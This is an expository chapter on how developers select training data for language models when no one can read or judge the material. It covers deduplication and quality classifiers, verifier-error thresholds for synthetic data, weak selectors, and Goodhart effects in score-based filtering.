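# Selecting training data that its selectors cannot judge

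## What it means to select data one cannot judge

Data selection means deciding what an AI model will learn from. A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, where it learns to predict text one token at a time (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word). Post-training then shapes how the model answers and behaves. Developers choose data for both stages, and for pretraining they choose from collections that no person or team could read.

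*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a training run by the Marin project, which trains language models and publishes its code and data recipes. The run began with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need roughly 144,000 years to get through them. Recent models whose parameters anyone can download train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, so the collection is not unusually large.

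### How a training set is made

Marin's pipeline is fairly representative of how developers assemble such a set, though details vary between organisations. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) points out that many of the organisations with the most experience do not share their methods.

Marin's pipeline starts with a catalogue of datasets. Most of the tokens come from a few large ones that AI2, Nvidia, Hugging Face and a European Union language-technology project built. These derive from general crawls such as Common Crawl, which had archived about 250 billion web pages by late 2023. The rest come from many smaller sources, including books, mathematics problems and illustrations stored as code. Marin therefore selects from text that others have already filtered by their own methods.

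The next step is deduplication. Open datasets overlap heavily because so many derive from the same crawls, and removing the repeats cut 2.33 billion documents from Marin's data, or 2.13 trillion tokens (about 8 per cent of the total). Decontamination then removes benchmark answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to score models, and a model trained on the answers will get a score that overstates its ability. Marin's software drops every document that shares an exact run of thirteen consecutive words with a benchmark, which removed another 13.66 billion tokens.

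One model then sorts the surviving documents by meaning into 40 topics. Another scores their quality and places each in one of five bands, with separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. The topics and bands combine to make 200 buckets. The last stage sets the data mixture, the proportions in which training draws on each bucket. Marin's team chose those proportions with the help of just over 1,000 small trial models.

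No step in this sequence requires anyone to judge an individual document. Deduplication compares documents with one another, and decontamination compares them with test questions. A model assigns the quality score. The average bucket holds more than 100 billion tokens, and every document in a bucket gets the same weight, whether it is carefully or carelessly written.

### Intrinsic quality and training value

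A selector is the person, rule, classifier, language model or optimisation procedure that decides which data to keep. In Albalak and colleagues' general formulation, a selection function φ turns a raw collection R into a dataset D = φ(R), with the aim that a model M trained on D does as well as possible on some objective f(M). In practice, φ consists of a utility function v, which assigns a number to each data point x, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to determine whether and how often to include x. For example, v(x) might be 1 for any document longer than ten tokens and 0 otherwise, or the estimated probability that x is a Wikipedia article. The mechanism might keep x only if v(x) exceeds 0.9, include it with probability v(x), or repeat it several times.

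Under this definition, truth, insight and good reasoning matter only so far as they raise f(M). The ordinary term "high-quality data" therefore needs to be split into two. Intrinsic quality is how true, well reasoned or insightful a piece of data is, whatever it does for a model. Training value is how much it improves a model trained on it, as measured on a stated target. The literature does not reliably distinguish them. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds no consensus definition of data quality: nearly all studies use the term to mean correctness or cleanness, and they disagree over whether diversity is part of quality or separate from it.

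A correct and original proof in algebraic geometry may teach a small model nothing, because the model lacks the background that connects one step to the next. Experiments have found a milder version of this effect. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small models tended to learn more from the written-out reasoning of small teacher models than from that of large ones, while large models benefited more from large teachers. The handicap was smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics than for a general model of the same size, and the paper conjectures that small models know too little of the subject. If that is right, the training value of a text depends on the model and the target as well as on the text itself.

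Dull text can be more useful for training than it looks. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large open study of how to filter web pages, compares models trained on filtered web text alone with models trained on the same text mixed with filtered material from a more respectable source. Web text alone gave the best average score on the study's core benchmarks, 31.7. Adding Wikipedia lowered the score to 31.0, books to 30.6, scientific papers to 31.5 and code to 30.0. The gaps are small (the one for scientific papers may well be noise), and they concern small models and one set of tests, but most people would have expected books to help. Even toxic text can be useful. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic pages made a model worse at recognising toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. Held similarly argues that messy documents are useful because much of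 the text a model has to handle in use will be messy too.

The *DataComp-LM* researchers had people try to judge training value directly. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors marked 499 web documents as good or bad for training a language model. Three people judged each document, and they had a list of the benchmark tasks to consult. To build their intuition, they received examples in which a noodle recipe and a rather stilted article about travel books were marked good, and a church's prayer-line schedule was marked bad. On average they agreed 71 per cent of the time.

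The researchers then tested whether filters that reproduced these verdicts also produced better models, and found that they did not. The filter closest to the human majority scored about 82 per cent on a measure of agreement where chance is 50, and the model trained on its selection scored about 28.5 per cent on the core benchmarks. In a family of much simpler classifiers, the best and the worst both agreed with people at about 73 per cent, and several classifiers in that family produced models that scored above 31 per cent. Five hundred documents is a small sample and the annotators were volunteers, so the results do not show that human judgement is worthless here. But people can evidently understand a document fully without knowing its training value.

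### Three reasons why a selector cannot judge

Intrinsic quality escapes selectors too, and for reasons that call for different remedies.

The most common reason selectors cannot judge their data is volume. An ordinary reader could form a sensible opinion of a recipe or a travel article, and the only difficulty is that there are billions of such pages. A selector can judge a sample, compare those judgments with a second reader's, and extend them to the rest by machine. This last step may go wrong, but people can discover the errors by reading more pages.

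In other cases, some people have the expertise to assess the material, but they are few and busy. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faced this problem in 2026. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee for STOC's 2027 meeting observes that people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". The fact that a paper had been submitted used to be some evidence of its quality, because researchers who knew the conference's standards held back their weaker work. The committee no longer expects authors unfamiliar with the field to do this. The two previous meetings drew about 800 papers each. The 99-member committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and the public list STOC later posted contained 1,665 submissions.

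Its countermeasures include a limit of five papers per author, public submissions under the authors' own names, and a video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers may use language models to check correctness and earlier literature, but only to support their own judgement. The video is mainly meant to ensure that speakers can present their results. It also helps a reviewer judge whether someone who understands the proof stands behind it, which is easier than assessing the proof itself. The committee is choosing conference talks, but its position is much like that of a developer who is choosing text for a model and has more technical material than experts have time to review.

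Some content is beyond every available expert. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics. He made it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and it came without a readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version runs to about 60,000 pages.

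The proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and that several independent checking programs accept it. About three hours earlier, the *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Association for Human Mathematics, a group critical of AI companies, had objected that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the document and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was right. The checks resolve the doubt about correctness but not the complaint about understanding, and the Lean and Mathlib statement leaves the explanation of the new ideas to future work.

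Correctness is only one part of intrinsic quality, and even the proof's author, Alpöge, is guessing about the rest. He has said he bets that most of the proof is unnecessary. Material is "beyond every available expert" only as of a particular date. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects early reactions, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's expectation that distilling the ideas will take years. Mathematicians will presumably do this piece by piece. Until they do, nobody can label even a sample of such material as deep or padded, so selectors cannot rely on labeled samples as they can when the problem is volume.

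### How much the choice of data matters

An experiment published in September 2026 tried to measure separately how much better data and better models have contributed to AI progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took a representative model recipe (its architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public text collection, then trained models from scratch on different combinations of recipe and collection. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more elaborately filtered. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

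Those figures come from small training runs, the largest of which used 1e19 arithmetic operations (FLOPs). By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 70,000 times as many. The researchers suspect that careful selection matters less for big models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. A strict filter may even hurt them, since it leaves so little data that training has to repeat the same text dozens of times. Much of the evidence also comes from a single training run per combination, with limited tuning of the settings.

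The choice of test matters at least as much as the scale. Scores came from ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Models trained on the Pile, which draws on 22 sources including biomedical papers, patents and computer code, did much worse on these than models trained on the older OpenWebText. This is probably because little of what a model learns from a patent carries over to questions in ordinary English prose. So the factor of 12.0 measures the data's training value for these benchmarks and doesn't show that the text itself is twelve times better.

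Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, also takes seriously the idea that most gains in training efficiency have come from better data. But it surveys estimates of the overall gain that range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and it describes a rival explanation in which a few changes in model design bring benefits that grow with computing power. Small training runs would largely miss those benefits, which is a reason to think that 3.7 understates the contribution of models. Even if the true ratio at large scale is close to 1, developers have as much reason to care about their data as about their architectures.

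### What can stand in for reading

A selector that cannot judge the material has to use other information. The easiest to obtain is resemblance to trusted text. Developers assemble a small reference set they believe is good, train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that score highest. People judge only the reference set, and a page can resemble good writing without being true or sensible. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines this method and disputes the notion of quality behind it.

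Another substitute is the data's effect on a trained model. Developers train on the data, or estimate what would happen if they did, and check the result on a target set, the examples or benchmarks that define success. Marin's mixture weights are based on this kind of information. The selector doesn't need to understand the text, so the method can be used even on material that no expert can follow. But it measures the data's training value for only one target, so a false document that raises the score counts as a good one.

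Finally, a selector can check the content without understanding it. Anything that accepts or rejects a candidate example is a verifier: a proof checker, a test suite for a program, a person, another model. The Riemann proof is an extreme case, since a community established that an argument was correct though nobody yet understands it. But a proof checker accepts a bloated argument as readily as a concise one, and it is useful only where someone has defined correctness in a form a computer can test. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts in Lean and number theory carefully vetted that formal statement, so human judgement was applied there rather than to the 17 million lines of proof.

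## When a weak judge can still pick good data

In many of the tasks for which developers want training data, good items are easier to recognise than to produce, so a selector can be weaker than whatever produced them. For example, someone who cannot solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute, because they only have to see whether any row, column or box repeats a digit, rather than search an enormous number of possible grids.

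In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured this gap on a linear algebra task. A symmetric five-by-five matrix has five eigenvalues, numbers that describe how it stretches space in five directions. Computing them takes a lot of work, but their sum always equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, so simple addition can rule out most wrong answers. The researchers trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 200,000 matrices and their eigenvalues, then tested it on new matrices, counting an answer as correct if its error was within 1 per cent.

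When the model took the most probable next token at every step, it got 20.2 per cent of the matrices right. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4 per cent of matrices, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was correct for only 19.2 per cent, slightly fewer than with no extra candidates. With a tolerance of half a per cent, at least one candidate was correct for 22.9 per cent of matrices, and the most probable candidate was correct for 2.4 per cent.

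So the model could produce many more good answers than it could identify. The 60.4 per cent figure assumes a selector that makes no mistakes. A real selector would do worse, by an amount that depends on its mistakes.

### How good the verifier has to be

Suppose a generator labels N examples and a fraction p of the labels is wrong. A verifier keeps each correct example with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. (Here φ is a number, not the selection function of the previous section.) It therefore keeps (1 − p)φN correct examples and pψN wrong ones. The correct survivors outnumber the wrong ones when

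(1 − p)φ > pψ, or equivalently p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues prove that this threshold separates success from failure for a linear classifier trained on yes-or-no labels, with a verifier that decides on each example independently. With unlimited data, a classifier trained on the examples the verifier keeps agrees with the best possible classifier in 100 per cent of cases if p is below the threshold and in 0 per cent if p is above it. The switch is abrupt because the random errors cancel out and the classifier learns whichever answer is more common, even by a bare majority.

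Suppose 600 of 1,000 examples are wrong (p = 0.6), and the verifier keeps 80 per cent of the correct examples (φ = 0.8) and 40 per cent of the wrong ones (ψ = 0.4). It keeps 320 correct examples and 240 wrong ones, so 43 per cent of the surviving labels are wrong. Training still succeeds because p is below the threshold, 1/(1 + ψ/φ) = 0.667. Without a verifier, φ and ψ are both 1, the threshold is 0.5, and training fails.

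This verifier makes the right decision on only 680 of the 1,000 examples. It could also accept a much smaller share of examples without changing the threshold, because only the ratio of ψ to φ matters. Rates of 0.08 and 0.04 would work just as well if the developer could generate ten times as much data.

Verifiers have an advantage in tasks with many possible answers, where knowing that one answer is wrong does little to identify the right one. With only two possible labels, anyone who can reject the wrong label can also supply the right one by switching to the other, so the theorem does not itself show that recognising is easier than producing.

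The threshold is also only as accurate as the estimate of ψ, and ψ depends on which generator's errors the verifier has to catch. Suppose the verifier in the example has a misconception. It accepts 90 per cent of wrong answers based on that misconception and 15 per cent of other wrong answers. If the misconception accounts for a third of the generator's 600 errors, the verifier accepts 180 of those and 60 of the rest, which gives the 240 above. Now suppose the generator shares the misconception, and two thirds of its errors come from it. The same verifier then accepts 360 of those and 30 of the rest, for a total of 390 wrong examples against 320 correct ones. ψ rises to 0.65, the threshold drops to 0.55, and training fails. At the extreme, if the verifier is a copy of the generator and keeps every answer it agrees with, it filters out nothing.

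If the misconception concerns one topic, wrong examples may outnumber correct ones on that topic even when most examples overall are correct. A large language model would probably learn the misconception in that case because, unlike a linear classifier, it can learn a separate rule for one topic.

### What happened when the researchers trained on the survivors

Feng and colleagues returned to the matrices to test how well the threshold predicts real training. They built verifiers that kept every answer that was within 1 per cent of the truth, plus a chosen share of the rest. Without verification, a new model trained on 10 million generated answers did worse than the generator, which had learned from 200,000 true ones. This is a case of model collapse, the decline of models that learn from unfiltered model output. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled.

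Between these extremes, the new model began to beat the generator when the verifier's threshold reached about 0.65. The paper describes this as close to the generator's error rate, but a generator that is right 20.2 per cent of the time has an error rate of about 0.8. At a threshold of 0.65, the wrong answers that passed the verifier would outnumber the correct ones by about two to one. Training probably succeeded anyway because five numbers can be wrong in so many ways that the errors don't reinforce a single wrong answer, as they do with yes-or-no labels, and because an answer that is 1.5 per cent off is still useful for training. If so, the majority condition is stricter than necessary for tasks with many possible answers, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

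A more capable model is not always a better verifier. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all of them. They compared several ways to choose which of these summaries to train on. In one, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3, Llama-2's successor, kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, as measured by word overlap with the professional ones, but its choices were about as useful as random ones. The fine-tuned Llama-2 chose better when it applied the same rule to its own summaries, and a model trained on its selection outperformed it.

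This is a problem for the argument about shared errors, because when Llama-2 selects from its own summaries, the selector and the generator have the same errors. But low perplexity doesn't mean that the model judged a summary correct. Llama-3's perplexity on a summary by Llama-2 may mostly reflect differences in how the two models write. Llama-2's own perplexity shows which articles it summarized with confidence, and the paper suggests that this favours examples that are easy to learn. The task also differed from the matrix task, where the model had to choose among answers to one question. Here it could choose among articles, most of them new to it, so the articles themselves supplied new information.

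In both experiments the researchers could measure φ and ψ (or a graded equivalent) on the generator's actual output, and the resulting threshold tracked how well training went. It correctly ranked Llama-3 below Llama-2. A developer who can get true answers for a small sample can make the same measurement before training, and it is better evidence of how well a verifier will select data than the verifier's general reputation.

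The amount of data matters too. In simulations with a verifier that was wrong about 8 per cent of the time, the best results came from training on about 10,000 examples, and adding more made the model worse. A likely reason is that random noise is the main problem in a small dataset, whereas a large one teaches the verifier's systematic mistakes more precisely. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this trade-off for verifiers with biased knowledge and finds conditions under which retraining improves the model and others under which it does harm. (Repeated rounds of generation and selection come up under self-generated data.)

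Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a regression model that generates numerical answers and a verifier that accepts only answers within δ of the truth. Reducing δ makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. It also changes which questions remain. If the model's own error is larger than the random variation in its answers, the verifier tends to accept answers to questions the model already answers well, from which it has the least to learn. When retraining updates only some of the model's parameters, its error can first fall and then rise as δ shrinks.

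### Scores, and the judge's own level

There is a simple formula for what a developer gains by keeping only the highest-scoring items. Put score and quality on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. An item with score s then has an expected quality of ρs. If the developer keeps the top fraction α, the average score of the kept items is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by α. For the top 10 per cent, the cut-off is 1.282 and the height there is 0.1755, so the gain in mean quality is

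ρ × 0.1755 / 0.1 = 1.755ρ standard deviations.

"Quality" can mean intrinsic quality or training value here, so long as ρ refers to the same one.

A mediocre judge with ρ = 0.5 therefore raises mean quality by 0.88 standard deviations, although about one kept item in six is still below the average of the original pool. Keeping only the top 1 per cent increases the gain to 2.665ρ, or 1.33 standard deviations for the same judge, which is as much as a judge with ρ = 0.76 gains by keeping 10 per cent. A huge pool can thus make up for a poor judge, which may partly explain why crude filters work on web crawls.

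All this assumes that the score means the same thing at the top of the range as in the middle, and often it won't. A reader who cannot follow a proof may see a gap where an expert sees an obvious step, and an unfamiliar idea can look like a mistake. Suppose a judge scores items perfectly up to its own level, which is one standard deviation above the mean. About 16 per cent of items are above that level, and the judge doesn't fully understand them. Their scores might stay flat, so that they all look equally good. Or the scores might fall as fast as they rose, so that an item two standard deviations above the mean looks average and one three above looks bad.

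| Judge | Correlation between score and quality | Mean quality of top 10% | Mean quality of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, but reliable at every level | 0.85 | 1.50 | 2.28 |
| Score flat above the judge's level | 0.97 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Score falls above the judge's level | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With a flat score, the developer does well at first but gains nothing by being choosier. With a falling score, being choosier concentrates the selection around the judge's own level. The 10 per cent of items that this judge scores highest include none of the true best 10 per cent, yet its scores correlate with quality at 0.85 over the whole pool, as well as the first judge's do. Someone who checked the judge on a random sample would see little wrong, since most of the sample would come from the range the judge can assess.

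This is one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Score and quality rise together across the pool as a whole, but may not among the top-scoring items that a developer gets by selecting hard on the score. In the milder, normal case, an item with a score of 3 from a judge with ρ = 0.5 has an expected quality of only 1.5. The score overstates quality there, but expected quality still rises with the score, whereas in the falling case it drops. Another form of the law arises when writers or text generators learn which features a filter scores highly and supply them without the quality, but selection can go wrong even when nobody games the filter.

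Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, offer a good example. They wanted to pick useful items from about 310,000 programming questions that language models had written and answered. Their score compares a question's perplexity on its own with its perplexity after the model has seen the answer:

score = log PPL(question) − log PPL(question given answer).

A low score suggests that the answer has little to do with the question. In one low-scoring pair, the question was just "Hi!" and the answer began with the stray word "compensated". An answer can get a high score by fitting its question, but also by repeating it, since repetition makes the question easy to predict. One question near the top of the ranking was about converting a "gritty sulla matrix" into a "fairly crisp supra array", which is nonsense, and its answer repeated the nonsense and added some generic code.

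The researchers trained a model on different quarters of the ranked data and tested it on four sets of programming problems. The second-highest quarter beat the highest on all four. On HumanEval, a standard test of short programming tasks, the second-highest quarter scored 77.4 per cent, the highest 73.2 and a random quarter 73.8. The ranking was informative, since the lowest quarter did worst or close to it on every set, but taking the top quarter was no better than picking at random. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

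### Deciding which examples deserve a label

A weak model can also help select data without judging whether anything is correct. *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) starts with a pool of unlabelled examples and a "surrogate", a model that predicts the labels better than chance. The surrogate's predictions determine which examples to label. A new model then trains on those examples with their true labels.

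One method is to favour examples for which the surrogate's prediction is uncertain. If the surrogate gives an example a probability q of belonging to one of two classes, then q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5 and close to zero when q is near 0 or 1. The researchers select each example with a probability proportional to (q(1 − q))^a. Positive values of a favour hard examples, negative values favour easy ones, and zero gives a random sample.

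The researchers tested this on 34,345 street images, where the task was to detect whether a car was present. The weakest surrogate was trained on only about 1,500 other images. When it favoured hard examples, a model trained on as little as 40 per cent of the pool did better than one trained on all of it. Using a surrogate trained on ten times as much data made almost no difference. When the researchers shrank the pool to 3,434 images, the weak surrogate beat the stronger ones. In simulations, performance declined gradually as the surrogate got worse.

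It seems odd that throwing away correctly labelled data could help. The explanation lies in how much each example tells the model compared with how much noise it adds. Let H(x) be the information an example x contributes about the model's parameters and G(x) the noise, with H and G as the averages over the pool. For a model with a single parameter, the researchers' condition reduces to this: dropping a few examples like x lowers the error if

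G(x)/H(x) > 2 × G/H,

so an example is worth dropping when its ratio of noise to information is more than twice that of the pool. If the model's assumptions fit the data perfectly and training maximises likelihood, then G(x) and H(x) are equal everywhere and the condition never holds. The benefit therefore depends on the model being somewhat wrong about the world, as real models are. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for limited computing power or unreliable labels: a well-chosen subset can then beat the full dataset.

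The best examples to favour depend on the setting. In the simulations, easy examples sometimes worked better when there were few examples per parameter. Taking only the hardest images worked well when the researchers kept most of the pool but badly when they kept less than about 30 per cent, presumably because the hardest images are too similar or too unrepresentative. A better surrogate can also select worse data, and the theory suggests this is because a surrogate's probabilities are not the right ones to use. It is safer to assume somewhat more uncertainty than those probabilities imply, and a weak surrogate may come closer to that by accident.

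These results are encouraging, but they depend on true labels obtained after selection. If the surrogate chooses badly, the developer wastes some money on labels, whereas a mistake by Feng's verifier puts a false example into the training set. When no available expert can assess the material, nobody can supply true labels, so the gentle decline that Kolossov and colleagues found can't be relied on.

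### Do small models rank data as large ones do?

If small models made much the same choices as large ones, developers could filter data cheaply, and a selector's ability would hardly matter. (This is separate from weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels, a subject for the section on extending human judgement.)

The early evidence was promising. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to choose training data for Llama-2-7B, which is more than 50 times larger. It scored the difficulty of each instruction-response pair by dividing the perplexity of the response given the instruction by the perplexity of the response alone. A ratio close to 1 means the instruction did little to help the model predict the response, and the method keeps the pairs with the highest ratios below 1. Across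 three datasets, GPT-2's and Llama-2's rankings had correlations of 0.68 to 0.80.

Training on the 5 per cent of the Alpaca dataset that GPT-2 ranked highest gave better results than training on all 52,000 examples. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers, and its verdicts were converted to a score where 1 is a draw and each additional 0.1 is a net lead of 10 percentage points in wins. GPT-2's selection scored 1.133, and Llama-2's own selection scored 1.303. But Alpaca is easy to improve on, since even a random 5 per cent scored 0.936, close to a draw. GPT-2 achieved a little over half of Llama-2's improvement over random selection, and took 8 minutes rather than 161.

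Selection uses only the top of a ranking, and the rankings agreed less there than the rank correlation across the whole list suggests. GPT-2's top 5 per cent shared only 24 to 42 per cent of its examples with Llama-2's, depending on the dataset. That is still far more than the 5 per cent expected by chance.

Agreement between models also doesn't prove that their shared criterion is useful. In the same study, GPT-2 and Llama-2 ranked examples by plain perplexity about as consistently as by the difficulty score, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.76. But a model trained on the top 5 per cent of Alpaca by GPT-2's perplexity lost heavily, scoring 0.261.

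*AttentionInfluence* (Hua, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to pretraining. Its selector was a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier words it draws on, specialise in retrieving information from earlier in a text. The researchers switched off the 5 per cent of heads that were best at this and measured how much worse the model became at predicting each document. They took a large relative drop as a sign that the document demands reasoning. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the full collection of 241 billion tokens plus an extra copy of the top fifth of documents, about 73 billion tokens.

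It scored 1.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than a model trained for just as long on the original collection, 2.7 points higher on school mathematics and 3.5 points higher on HumanEval, a coding test. It scored 1 to 2 points lower on some tests of common sense, and its average over all benchmarks rose from 44.5 to 45.3. So a small selector can improve a larger model's training, mostly in the areas its score was designed to find.

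A larger selector, with 7 billion parameters, did better still. Its choices led to an MMLU score of 53.2, compared with 51.5 for the small selector and 50.1 for no selection. It also picked documents from areas that the small selector had mostly skipped, including cooking, economics and some kinds of code. On C-Eval, a Chinese-language test, the large selector's choices raised the score by 3 points, while the small selector's slightly lowered it. Hua and colleagues take this gain as a sign of broader generalisation, since the collection is mostly English.

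The *QAQ* experiments are a clearer example. Lei and colleagues calculated their score with two models, one with 6.7 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. The rankings had a correlation of about 0.7, and the top halves shared 76.1 per cent of their examples. Training on the large model's half gave a HumanEval score of 78.0 per cent, the same as the full dataset, while the small model's half gave 72.6, even though this much agreement would usually make the small model an acceptable substitute. Unless it was luck, the difference came from the roughly one quarter of each half that the two did not share.

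The gap could well be due to luck. It amounts to nine of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the researchers trained once on each selection and reported the best checkpoint. On another of their tests, MBPP+, the small model's selection was ahead by 0.3 points. The large scorer was also the model they then trained, as was Llama-2 in the *Superfiltering* comparison. Its advantage may come from choosing data that suits that particular model rather than from being more capable. The *AttentionInfluence* comparison is less open to this objection, and the larger selector won there too.

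Lei and colleagues also trained on the examples on which the two models disagreed most. They reasoned that an example the large model ranks high and the small one ranks low is probably sound but beyond the small model's level. A model trained on a quarter of the data chosen this way scored 77.4 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 74.4 per cent for the quarter that both models ranked highest. This fits the idea that a judge's scores are unreliable for examples above its own level. But the opposite quarter, which the small model ranked high and the large one low, gave the best results of all on two other tests, MBPP and MBPP+.

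## Quality classifiers and what their scores measure

Most leading language models are trained on web pages selected partly with a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages. People exercise judgement at the start, when they pick a reference set or write a grading scheme.

### How the filter works

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study by researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford, describes the usual procedure, which starts with a raw collection, a reference set and k, the fraction of the raw collection to keep.

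1. Turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for documents with similar content and wording. The study used a model called sBert, which produces 384 numbers per document. FastText, a faster and cruder tool, is a common alternative.
2. Draw equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the raw collection, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Here the classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each of the 384 numbers a weight and adds them up.
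3. Run the classifier on the raw documents. Each gets a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it came from the reference set.
4. Find the score that only a fraction k of raw documents exceed, and keep the documents above it.

Nobody marks any page as bad. The classifier's negative examples are random pages from the crawl, and some of them are excellent.

OpenAI used a classifier of this kind for GPT-3 in 2020, with some randomness in the selection. Meta's LLaMA used Wikipedia as its reference set, and Google's PaLM used Wikipedia and books. In 2024 *DataComp-LM* gave researchers a common pool of 240 trillion tokens and 53 tests for comparing filters. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, used a less authoritative reference set: answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and OpenHermes, a collection of instructions with answers written by language models.

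FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face released in the same year, uses a rubric for educational value instead of a reference set. Its developers wrote the rubric and had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, grade a sample of pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a small model to predict the grades, because running the large one on the whole crawl would have cost too much. According to *Pretraining data curation*, a teaching page, the sample was 500,000 pages, and the filter cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Under the additive rubric, a page gets its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, and the fourth and fifth points go to clearly written material pitched no higher than grade school.

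The rubric seems to work with other graders too. *TBDFiltering* (2026) used the FineWeb-Edu prompt in its own filter and trained models on 172 billion tokens of the filtered data. These models did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random sample. They also beat models trained with FineWeb-Edu's method, but the paper calls that comparison inconclusive because the two filters used different language models as graders.

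Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters throw away about 90 per cent of the data. Their own dataset combines several classifiers to keep more.

### What the score ranks

It is natural to think that a reference-set classifier picks the pages most like the reference set. It doesn't, and a short derivation shows why. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the reference set and p_raw(x) the probability of drawing it from the crawl. The classifier saw equal numbers of each, so by Bayes' rule the best possible score is

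s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_raw(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_raw(x).

The score r/(1 + r) increases with the likelihood ratio r, so ranking documents by score gives the same order as ranking them by r. A document can rank high because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare in the crawl.

Suppose that there are only three kinds of page, in these made-up proportions:

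| Kind of page | Raw crawl | Reference set | Ratio r | Top 30% by score | Top 5% by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and menus | 70% | 5% | 0.07 | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary prose | 25% | 50% | 2 | 83% | 0% |
| Worked explanations | 5% | 45% | 9 | 17% | 100% |

Ordinary prose is the most common content in the reference set, but worked explanations rank above it because they are so rare in the crawl. A mild filter removes the spam and makes the crawl more like the reference set, while a strict filter keeps only explanations and so matches the reference set less closely than the mild one. Summing the smaller of the two shares in each row gives a rough measure of overlap with the reference set. The overlap is 35 per cent for the raw crawl, 67 per cent for the top 30 per cent of pages, and 45 per cent for the top 5 per cent.

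A developer who wants to match the reference set's mix of pages can use importance sampling, which draws each page with a probability proportional to r. In the example, this gives 5 per cent spam, 50 per cent prose and 45 per cent explanations, the same as in the reference set.

Any difference between the two collections affects the ratio, even if it has nothing to do with quality. The Apple and Oxford researchers found a clear example in OpenOrca, a set of about three million instructions and model-written answers. Its texts are shorter than the average web page, so the classifier gave short pages higher scores. The preference went away only when the researchers compared OpenOrca with raw pages of similar length. They spotted this preference because length is easy to measure, and other accidental preferences are presumably harder to find.

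### Better test scores with less resemblance

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* trained models with 350 million parameters on progressively stricter selections from RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. It repeated this with several reference sets and measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, and its loss on the reference set, meaning how badly it predicted that set's text.

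Accuracy generally rose as the filter got stricter. The exception was when the reference set was mathematical web pages, where a very strict filter selected text that was probably too specialised. Loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose. With the reference sets OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. So the models got better at the test while their training data moved away from the text that was supposed to define quality.

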